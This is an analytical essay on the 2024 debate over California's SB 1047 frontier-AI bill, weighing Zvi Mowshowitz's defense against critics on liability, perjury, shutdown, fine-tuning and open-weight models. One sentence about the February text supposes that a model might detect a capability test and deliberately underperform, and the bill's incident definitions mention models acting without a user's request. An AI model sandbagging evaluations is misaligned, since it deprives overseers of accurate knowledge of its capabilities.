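# Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of California's SB 1047 against its critics

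## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it change during 2024?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that train the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions, follow it, and take precautions against a short list of catastrophes. Legislators amended the text ten times, so an accurate objection to the April draft could no longer be accurate by August. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

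Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, defended the bill through most of those changes. He is not a lawyer. He worries that future AI systems could kill everyone, but he is otherwise skeptical of regulation. He read the entire bill and took his readers through it clause by clause, quoting the legal language and then restating it in plain English. He did this in February in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, and on 2 May he published a long question-and-answer post responding to every objection he could collect. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* followed in June, and he published his fullest reading, *Guide to SB 1047*, on 20 August. Two later posts cover the bill's final stage: *SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (AB 3211 was a separate California bill on watermarking AI-generated media) and *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

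Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The bill's main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, and Mowshowitz noted in February 2024 that nobody had yet reached it. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on additional data, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. People in the debate often called these models "open source".

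### The final text, applied to one developer

The version that the legislature sent to Newsom, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The company would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations costing $150 million, for example, would have met both tests. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations threshold with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Neither body could have changed the cost threshold, which would have moved only with inflation.

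A firm that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Mowshowitz told his readers that below that threshold, the original developer would stay responsible for the altered copy. That was almost certainly the intent, but the enrolled bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excludes cheaper copies altogether, and a court would probably have had to correct this.

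Before training starts, the company must protect the model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It must be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It must also write and carry out a safety and security protocol (SSP). The protocol explains how the company will take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It describes how the company will test the model, how the tests account for changes other people might later make to it, when the company would order a shutdown, and how it may revise the protocol. The protocol must be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company followed it, and the company must make senior staff responsible for compliance.

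Critical harm means one of four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
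- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm that flows from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count.

The company has further duties before it releases a trained model or uses it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It must assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing. It must also take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, the company may not release or use the model.

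Within 30 days of a model's first use or release, the company must send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement covers the harms the model might cause, the chance that the protocol will prove insufficient, and how the signing officer checked compliance. Every year, the company must file a new statement, review its protocol and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor. It must also report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. These are events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, such as theft of the model's weights, a failure of the controls, or a model acting without a user's request.

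SB 1047, which Mowshowitz called a transparency bill at heart, would have made less public than he thought. In the *Guide* he wrote that developers must publish their safety test results and an assessment of catastrophic risk. The enrolled text required them to publish only the protocol and the auditor's report, each with redactions for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Test results would have stayed in the company's files, and the risk assessment would have gone to the Attorney General. The bill exempted the Attorney General's copies of the protocol and audit report from public records requests but had no matching exemption for the compliance statement, so a journalist might have obtained one.

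SB 1047 would also have regulated operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full theoretical speed. When a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. The bill would have barred developers from preventing employees from taking evidence of violations or unreasonable risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. These protections would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers as well. The bill would also have created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funded it.

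### From February to August

The bill was quite different when it was introduced. FastDemocracy (2024) lists its ten amended versions, and most of the substance changed in four of the steps below.

| Text | Models covered | Other main features | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | "Positive safety determination" before training; Frontier Model Division | "Good faith effort", with loopholes |
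| April–May | Over 10^26 FLOP, or what that much would have achieved in 2024 | Limited duty exemption replaces the determination | Well aimed, with two serious drafting problems |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original compute shifts responsibility | "Severely weakened", with one very welcome fix |
| 20 June–3 July | As on 5 June | No limited duty exemption; fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in place of the 25% rule; Board of Frontier Models; audits from 2028 | – |
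| 19–22 August | As on 5 June, plus fine-tunes over 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Reasonable care; no perjury penalty; no Frontier Model Division; fines only after harm or imminent risk; audits from 2026 | The best light-touch bill available |

The February version of the bill required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, meaning an ability to make catastrophic harms significantly easier to cause. A developer that could do so was exempt from most duties. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score below an existing model on standard benchmarks, but Mowshowitz thought this test could fail in several ways. A developer could lower its model's scores by leaving out relevant training data, or an earlier developer might have inflated the scores used for comparison. A model might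 detect the test and deliberately underperform, or the benchmarks might measure the wrong thing. He also disliked the public computing cluster, doubted a rule requiring sellers of computing to post uniform prices, and was uneasy about California acting as if it were the federal government. He thought that anyone who wanted to ignore the bill probably could, but that it would help on balance.

By the end of April, the determination had become the limited duty exemption, which a developer claimed by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the model lacked hazardous capability. In his 2 May post, Mowshowitz defended this arrangement and asked for two changes. First, someone who adds a great deal of training to another company's model should take over responsibility for it; he suggested a threshold of 25% of the original compute. Second, regulators should judge a model's dangers against what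 people could already do with models known to be safe, because comparing it with having no such model at all would make almost any useful system look hazardous.

The June text contained versions of both, and he said so in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, but he was dismayed by a change to the definition of a covered model. Until then a model was covered if it used 10^26 operations *or* matched what that much computing would have achieved in 2024. Performance at the 2024 level gets cheaper every year, so this definition would have covered more developers over time, most of whom could then have claimed the exemption. The new definition required 10^26 operations *and* a cost above $100 million. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price a developer could use roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before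 the bill applied, and more each year as computing got cheaper. Mowshowitz blamed lobbying and false claims for the change. He conceded that it might matter little in practice, because a model trained for $100 million in 2026 would be behind the leading models and could have had the exemption anyway.

In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out amendments that removed the exemption. The amended bill would cover fewer companies, but those companies would have to meet the full set of duties for every covered model, even one they believed was harmless.

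The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the largest set of amendments 11–3 on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group that supported the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They removed the perjury penalty, the uniform-price rule, and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that was to issue guidance and receive filings. Most of the office's remaining work passed to the Government Operations Agency. The Attorney General could seek fines from developers only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The early-summer amendments had already replaced the 25% rule for fine-tuning with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the August text added a minimum cost of $10 million.

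Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions had required them to send only to the Frontier Model Division. The first mandatory audit also moved from 2028 to 2026, according to the successive official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Neither Calvin nor Mowshowitz included this change in his list of August amendments.

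Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. Its "support if amended" letter proposed a shift from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. The state would stop prescribing precautions in advance, and developers would write serious protocols because they would be held responsible for the consequences. The narrower fines follow directly from that proposal. Mowshowitz reported that the company also wanted the Frontier Model Division removed, and he credited it with many of the August changes without specifying which. Calvin attributed some changes to other sources. For example, he said uniform pricing was dropped in response to startups and larger companies, and the fine-tuning floor was added out of concern for open-source developers. One forum commenter worried about AI risk, writing in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, called Anthropic's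 focus on "actual catastrophes" particularly concerning because it leaves the state waiting for one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) still objected that the auditing rules kept some pre-harm enforcement. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the Government Operations Agency could now set binding requirements for private auditors, whereas the old division had only issued guidance to them.

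By August, the bill was weaker in most respects than the one Mowshowitz had lamented in June, but he liked it better. In the *Guide* he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get", though he would have preferred a stronger law and found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a disaster. He explained that the amendments had reduced the costs much more than the benefits, and that the public most lacked information about what the developers were doing. That reasoning is coherent, but it depends on the disclosure provisions, the part of the bill he had described too generously.

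The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day, 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. In May, before the bill narrowed, the Senate had passed it 32 to 1. At most eight of the 40 senators did not vote yes then, so unless the membership changed, at least one of the nine who voted no in August had voted yes in May. Mowshowitz had written nine days before the Senate's August vote that he knew of nobody who had gone from support to opposition. The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September.

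## What could a developer have been held liable for?

Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, raised the liability objection in April 2024 in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that developers would have to "guarantee" under penalty of perjury that their models had no hazardous capability, and that nobody can guarantee that about a general-purpose tool. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to promise that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

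Others doubted that a developer could honestly sign such a statement. The researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out that users can "jailbreak" any model (talk it out of its safeguards), so she saw no way to give the required assurance in good faith. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, thought developers could not account for a model's hazardous capabilities before training it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

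### What a developer had to promise

SB 1047 never required a guarantee, but the draft current when Ball wrote was stricter than the one people argued about that summer. A marked-up copy of the bill from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers later replaced the draft's February wording, "reasonably exclude the possibility", with "provide reasonable assurance". The limited duty exemption that depended on this promise was also optional. Ball himself explained in May that a developer could train its model without certifying anything if it took the bill's precautions.

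Mowshowitz said that reasonable assurance was an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence, based on sufficient evidence and professional judgment. He took this definition from Anthropic's Claude model and said it matched his own understanding. The summer text of the bill specified only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), known as a16z, made the fair criticism in a letter to Wiener that this left the standard undefined.

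Mowshowitz told Taylor that developers should test what a model can do after it has been jailbroken, or after its safety training has been stripped out if users can download it, because they should assume users will do this. He thought he could give reasonable assurance on that basis for every model then available to the public, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. He agreed that this looked hard for later models and might become impossible at some level of capability, in which case the rule would cap what companies could release. Mowshowitz considered that cap part of the bill's purpose. Taylor thought it showed that the bill was unworkable, and that legislators should either drop it or ban training such models outright.

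In August, reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance as the bill's standard. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a fact-check by a Washington think tank, judged the new standard probably less demanding but far better established, with centuries of precedent. That precedent weakens the objection that the standard is vague but doesn't remove it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, had already objected to "reasonableness" itself in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). He imagined a developer who takes precautions that seem sensible today, and a prosecutor who persuades a jury years later that they were not. But Ng blurred civil and criminal liability, because such a finding would have led to civil penalties, not the "conviction" he mentioned.

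His point about hindsight still holds after that correction. Mowshowitz replied that reasonable care weighs costs against benefits, already governs most of life, and is better than the alternatives of a government checklist or strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm however careful it was. But he also wrote in the *Guide* that the term means "whatever judges and juries decide it means". A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have followed a good protocol and still lost. In May Mowshowitz had called a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions "a complete defense", but the enforcement clause he quoted in August has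 no such defense.

Ball was also right that the bill required precautions before training. Mowshowitz had argued in February that it did not, because a developer that could not show in advance that its model was safe could certify it afterwards. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball quoted the passage listing what such a developer had to do "before initiating training", including cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and compliance with official guidance. Under the spring text, developers also could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Scott Alexander, a blogger broadly sympathetic to the bill, found that rule puzzling in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, since a developer can test a model only once it exists. The August amendments moved specific tests from before training to before release.

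### Which harms counted

Quintin Pope, another researcher, worried about ordinary crime. The FBI put losses from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. Pope reasoned that if 5% of criminals used the most capable open model, it would play a part in about $625 million of losses a year. This would exceed the bill's $500 million threshold even if the criminals would have stolen as much without the model.

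Mowshowitz replied that email fraud against thousands of separate victims is neither an attack on critical infrastructure nor a crime by an autonomous model, so it would not count toward the $500 million. He argued that a large dollar total alone could not amount to a harm of "comparable severity" either, because the conditions about infrastructure and autonomy would then have no purpose. He still found the worry reasonable and asked for wording that limited the bill to acute, concentrated harm.

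The final definition has no such wording, but its "precise instructions" test for cyberattacks largely addresses Pope's objection. It also weakens Ball's example of someone using GPT-4 to write a phishing email aimed at a wastewater plant.

Mowshowitz conceded more to the critics about the baseline for judging whether a model had enabled a harm. The spring text compared the model with a world that had no covered models at all. He thought this was too broad, because a model that does payroll well might save a terrorist group enough money to hire a weapons maker, and its developer could then be liable. But he also explained why the test could not be whether the harm was possible without *this* model. If two companies, Acme and Zenith, released equally dangerous models, each could say that the criminals would otherwise have used the other's, and neither would be responsible. He had asked for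 the baseline to be models known to be safe, and the June text adopted a version of this.

The final bill partly undid this change. Its exclusion for publicly available information applied only if the information was available from sources "other than a covered model", so Zenith could not have relied on it by showing that Acme's model, which everybody considered safe, gave the same answer. Mowshowitz noted the wording in August without objecting to it.

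Mowshowitz relied on the requirement that the model cause or "materially enable" the harm, which he took to mean that the attacker could not have caused the harm by other means. A court might have read it that way, but the exclusions he quotes are narrower. They cover public information, other software to which the model contributed nothing material, and harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

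### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047. The civil penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, at market cloud prices, for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model with $140 million of compute, those caps were $14 million and $42 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees. If a first violation led to a $500 million disaster, the maximum penalty would have been less than 3% of the loss, so damages would have been a much larger risk for the company. Victims would have kept their existing right to sue for negligence.

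Mowshowitz's summary of the August limit on fines was narrower than the clause he quoted. He wrote that the state could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled *critical* harm, but the clause covers any violation that causes bodily injury, property damage or theft. A developer whose poor security let someone steal its model could apparently have been fined even if the thief never used it.

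Courts could also have intervened before any harm occurred. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before continuing to sell access to a model. Mowshowitz thought the state would rarely meet the standard for such an order.

Wiener's account of enforcement was wrong when he gave it. In a letter of 1 July to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs" (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). Legislators did not limit fines to cases of harm or imminent threat until August, and even then a fine did not require a catastrophe.

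### Could a developer have gone to jail?

Until August, the bill required developers to make its certifications under penalty of perjury, a felony that carries up to four years in prison in California. In February Ball wrote that any developer who mistakenly called a model safe would risk that sentence. He doubted his own reading, because perjury usually requires a statement the speaker knows to be false and a forecast can hardly be that, but he said he preferred to take the bill as written. However, the bill as written said "perjury", which requires knowing falsehood, so a mistake would not qualify.

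Ball's next argument was stronger. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he pointed out that the Senate Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. He also noted that the proposed Frontier Model Division would write model jury instructions, which he took to be for perjury trials. The committee's estimate confirms that the criminal penalty was real. The jury instructions are weaker evidence, because the factors he quotes concern how thorough a developer's precautions were, which is much more relevant to a civil case about care than to a perjury trial.

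Y Combinator went further, writing in a letter also signed by about 140 AI startups that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). This was false. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury, and Brookings agreed that a perjury conviction in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) was more careful, warning in its opposition letter of possible imprisonment for "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities.

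Mowshowitz had also argued in May that only deliberate liars were at risk, and that prosecutors almost never charged even them. He cited 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, and nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. These appear to be the wrong statistics, because SB 1047 would have relied on California's own perjury law. The nine convictions also seem to be federal, since he noted that none came from the Northern District, which is a federal court district. Brookings also considered perjury charges rare, but Ball objected to defending a harsh law by saying that officials would seldom enforce it, because that leaves officials to choose whom to prosecute.

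The best case against the clause came from a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, in the firm's letter of 2 August. He accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued that an executive would have had to swear to the size of harms that nobody could measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote risk. Lawyers would then advise listing every conceivable risk, making the documents less informative. This defensive paperwork was quite likely, although an honest executive had little chance of going to prison.

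### Was it all illegal already?

Mowshowitz's strongest argument responded to critics who called the bill pointless because the law already punished what it targeted. He agreed that a company whose negligence leads to a catastrophe can already be sued. He argued that the bill therefore could not threaten a lawful business, and that a company that felt threatened must have been planning to be negligent and hoping to get away with it.

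The premise is mostly sound. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited a section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". Ramaswamy replied that contracts between software companies and their customers often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That limit might matter after a cyberattack that mainly interrupted business, but it offers little protection to a company whose negligence gets people killed.

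The conclusion does not follow, because a careful company would also have had new obligations. Negligence law requires nothing of a developer that harms nobody, while SB 1047 would have required it to write a protocol, file statements, report incidents and hire an auditor every year. Mowshowitz accepted in the *Guide* that the audits might impose costs that were not otherwise necessary. He cited a prediction market, which he called "very lightly traded", that gave an 81% chance of an audit being available for under $500,000, and concluded that audits were unlikely to cost more than 1% of training compute. Three annual audits at $500,000 each would come to slightly over 1% of the cost of a $140 million model. The estimate is rough, but a company training such a model could have paid several times as much.

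The effect of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. Ball argued that courts settle the meaning of a new law through slow, expensive litigation, which can put a young company out of business before the case is decided. The $100 million threshold weakens his point about young companies, but a large developer could still have delayed a safe release because its lawyers could not predict what a jury would decide.

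Mowshowitz's own list of what the bill added also sits awkwardly with the claim that it changed little. Besides whistleblower protections and disclosure, he named three changes to liability:

- Courts would take the safety protocol and risk assessment into account, and plaintiffs would have written evidence of what the company knew and did.
- The Attorney General could sue and seek fines, which made it more likely that a negligent company would pay.
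- The law would state explicitly that developers had to consider modified copies of their models.

He regarded these as benefits, and they are for anyone who wants negligent companies to pay for the damage they do. But a company's expected liability depends on its chance of being sued as well as on the legal standard, and the bill was meant to raise that chance. Wiener told startups that SB 1047 created no new liability for them, which was true for any company below the threshold, but a16z was right that companies above it faced new liability.

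### Was the opposition dishonest?

In August, Mowshowitz wrote in the *Guide* that a16z and Meta were leading a "deeply dishonest campaign" to spread claims they knew were false and create a false impression of mass opposition.

Some of a16z's claims were false. In June, the firm published an interview, Midha (2024), *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, in which its partner Anjney Midha said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms. The bill's text at that time expressly did not require certainty. Brookings found that opponents had misrepresented the safety standard, the perjury clause and the range of companies covered. It considered a fourth complaint, about the shutdown requirement, more ambiguous because the bill's wording that summer was unclear.

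It is harder to show that a16z knew its claims were false. The introduction to the June interview describes the perjury risk fairly accurately, as a danger for those who misrepresent a model to the state, but Midha then says founders risk "jail time" just for advancing the technology. Ramaswamy's August letter quotes the sentence saying that certainty is not required, so the firm's lawyers had read it by then, yet the claim about proof is still on the firm's website. This looks at best like indifference to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that anyone set out to lie. Ramaswamy rejected Wiener's description of the firm as fearmongers and said its concerns were substantive, which was true of several of its concerns about perjury, vagueness and new liability.

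The bill's defenders made mistakes too. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused a16z of "outright lies" and wrote that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, but the early drafts had stricter wording. Wiener had misdescribed enforcement in a letter meant to correct others' inaccuracies. These errors were less inflammatory than telling founders they might go to prison, but they show how easily either side could misstate a text that kept changing.

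There is much less evidence for the charge against Meta. The Nation (2024) reported that Meta and Google had taken unusually strong positions against the bill, but this does not show dishonesty, and Mowshowitz's post does not quote a false statement by Meta. Scott Alexander, though on Mowshowitz's side, doubted how much a16z had led the opposition. In a later post for Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, he called the firm's campaign dishonest but described the firm as "only one of several major players".

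Alexander's account partly supports the complaint that the opposition was manufactured. Opponents released a poll with heavily slanted wording, while a second poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, found Californians in favor by 62% to 25%. But a popular bill can have many sincere opponents, and the startups that signed Y Combinator's letter were real companies.

a16z partner Martin Casado called the August amendments "window dressing" that did not address "the real issues or criticisms", according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. The amendments removed the perjury clause, to which his firm had devoted a whole section of its letter thirteen days before the committee approved the changes.

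## Would the bill have hurt open models, startups and researchers?

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from people who feared it would harm open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, which startups and academics download and adapt for free. Some thought the bill would ban such models. Others thought it would make releasing them too risky for Meta, which would hurt everyone who builds on them.

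### The shutdown requirement

A developer cannot switch off a copy of its model that is running on someone else's computer, so critics read the bill's requirement for a "full shutdown" capability as a ban on releasing weights. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build the capability into the models themselves, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

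Mowshowitz replied that the requirement had never applied that broadly, because the spring text covered only computers within a person's "custody, control, or possession". Scott Alexander found this wording slightly ambiguous, but reported in Astral Codex Ten that Wiener's office had confirmed the narrow reading to *Asterisk* magazine. The 5 June text added an exception for models released under a standard license that nobody negotiates individually. The Chamber found this exception hard to interpret.

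The committee then rewrote the definition and created a new ambiguity. Its version listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so only the derivatives had the condition about control. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the condition probably applied to downloaded copies too. The committee also assured open-source developers that it did not want a kill switch in the models they used. But someone who read the second item alone could reasonably have worried. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), added the condition to that item as well. In the *Guide*, Mowshowitz called people who still raised the objection "either misinformed or lying". That was fair given the August text, but harsh on anyone who had formed their view in July.

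Mowshowitz disliked the exemption. In his February post he pointed out that a shutdown is useful in an emergency only if it happens everywhere, including on machines the developer doesn't control. Nobody could recall an open model that turned out to be dangerous, and the bill didn't require developers to be able to. The June text also required developers to report safety incidents only for models under their control. Mowshowitz saw both provisions as favors to open developers that weakened the bill's protection. Developers still had to secure the weights during training and test the model before releasing it, but he thought the leading open developers already did so.

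### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy?

In February, Mowshowitz told readers that anyone working from an existing model was "fine". This was true for the person doing the fine-tuning, but he had overlooked the company that made the original. Quintin Pope and others pointed out that the bill set no limit on how much training someone could add to a copy before it stopped being a derivative. By May, Mowshowitz agreed this was a loophole. In his example, an imaginary company, Acme, takes a large Llama model and trains it with another 10^27 operations, ten times the bill's main threshold. Meta would have remained responsible for the result, and Acme would have had no obligations under the bill even though it had done most of the training.

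The June amendments fixed this, and later amendments changed the rule again. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25. At Jack Clark's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the original training would cost $140 million and the fine-tuning $28 million.

| Text | When responsibility passes to the fine-tuner | Responsible in this example |
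|---|---|---|
| February–May | Never | Original developer |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute, here 5 × 10^25 | Original developer |
| 20 June–3 July | At 3 × 10^25 | Fine-tuner |
| August | At 3 × 10^25, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Fine-tuner |

Responsibility in this case therefore moved in late June, and the August amendments did not change that. Orrick (2024), a law firm, described the July threshold without mentioning a minimum cost. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million, so the $10 million minimum would have mattered only if the price of computing fell by more than half. The fixed threshold was also better for original developers than the 25% rule whenever the original model used more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At Clark's price, every covered model did, since a smaller one would have cost less than $100 million.

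Below the threshold, the original developer still had to consider what other people might do to its model. This requirement was much harder to fix, and the Assembly committee doubted that developers could meet it. The committee cited leaked figures, which it considered roughly right, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). According to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original training data. Yet the bill made the developer responsible for changes that used up to nearly a third as much computing as the smallest covered model.

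Nick Moran, a critic of the bill, compared a harmless open model to a blank book, whose seller is not to blame for what a buyer writes in it. He imagined someone fine-tuning a model that knew no chemistry on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz answered that if a cheap fine-tune was enough to make the model dangerous, the developer had done most of the work for the attacker. The comparison would hold only if the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training. A court would also have to ask whether the altered model helped the attacker more than the manuals alone.

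Charles Foster, another critic, raised the harder case of someone combining one developer's safe model with another developer's dangerous one. The final text largely dealt with this by excluding harms from combined software if the covered model had not materially contributed to them. Calvin gave a similar assurance about modified models, saying the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

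### If an open model cannot be made safe

These changes left a disagreement that redrafting could not settle. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, and users can then remove the safeguards it trained into the model. The same legal standard might therefore allow a company to sell access to a model but not to publish it.

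Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might hold back open models more than closed ones. If it did, he thought, that would be because open models were more dangerous. He thought developers should not release a model if they could not reduce its risk of catastrophe with reasonable care, and he asked opponents to say openly whether they wanted such models released anyway.

In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that he was "not wedded to open-source frontier AI", and that if models became seriously dangerous and a company still planned to publish them, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he saw no proof that this had happened or would happen. He argued that open-source software had flourished because its developers could disclaim liability, and he wanted strong evidence before legislators weakened that protection. Mowshowitz thought that waiting for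 such evidence would mean acting too late. They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof while nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be.

John Pressman, who suggested changes to the bill, made the critics' best case. He argued that any widely used general technology will also help some criminals, so an absolute limit on harm also limits how useful the technology can be. He wanted regulators to weigh the extra benefit of an open release against the extra harm. Mowshowitz replied that this would have to happen before release, because nobody can take back a model's weights afterward. But he conceded in May that the bill might block a model whose release would pass a cost-benefit test.

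The August text moved partway toward Pressman's position, since reasonable care balances costs against benefits and the ban on release applied only to "unreasonable" risks. However, the factors it listed for judging a developer's care did not include the benefits to startups, researchers or the public. Ball also noted that safeguards that survive fine-tuning might make a model perform worse, and the bill gave no guidance on that trade-off.

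This could have hurt startups even if the bill didn't apply to them. Midha, the a16z partner, said that when Meta or the French company Mistral releases a model, other startups build on that investment. If Meta withheld one, those startups would have to use an older model or pay a competitor for access. Ball had argued in Hyperdimensional in February that the freedom to modify existing models is worth little if nobody can publish new ones to modify.

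Mowshowitz agreed in the *Guide* that this was the one plausible way the bill could hurt small companies, although he discussed it under the heading "False Claim". He answered that Meta would be unwise to release such a model even under existing law. This assumes that Meta would hold back only dangerous models. A cautious legal department might also hold back some safe ones, and people outside the company would bear much of the loss. Alexander offered to bet that Meta would keep releasing its models in the near term, while they could not yet help build nuclear weapons or attack the power grid. He was probably right, but the bill was vetoed, so nobody could test the prediction.

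### Startups and academics

Critics also claimed that the bill would regulate small developers directly. Casado said in the spring that it threatened academic research and California's AI industry. Midha called it a "regressive tax" and "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves while smaller ones could not afford to comply. Mowshowitz replied that nobody spending less than $100 million on a model had any duties under the bill, apart from large fine-tuners and the operators of big computing clusters. He added that Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, even though it was supposed to protect them from "Little Tech".

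That reply was correct about the August version of the bill but not the February one. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball quoted the original definition, which covered any model that performed similarly to one trained on 10^26 operations, however little the model cost. He concluded that the bill would apply to startups as their methods became more efficient. Mowshowitz thought this might eventually affect Mistral and Meta, "not small start-ups". Ball replied that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees, while Meta had more than 60,000. Ball had read the text correctly, though Mowshowitz was right that no open model then available came close to the threshold.

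Mowshowitz defended this broad reach. In May he imagined that by 2027 many smaller companies might have models as capable as GPT-5, and that none of them could honestly claim an exemption. He thought the law should still apply to them, because a model that is cheaper to train is no less dangerous. His later answer to critics about startups depended on the $100 million minimum, which he had lamented in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Much of what he called nonsense in August had become nonsense only because legislators had narrowed the bill against his wishes.

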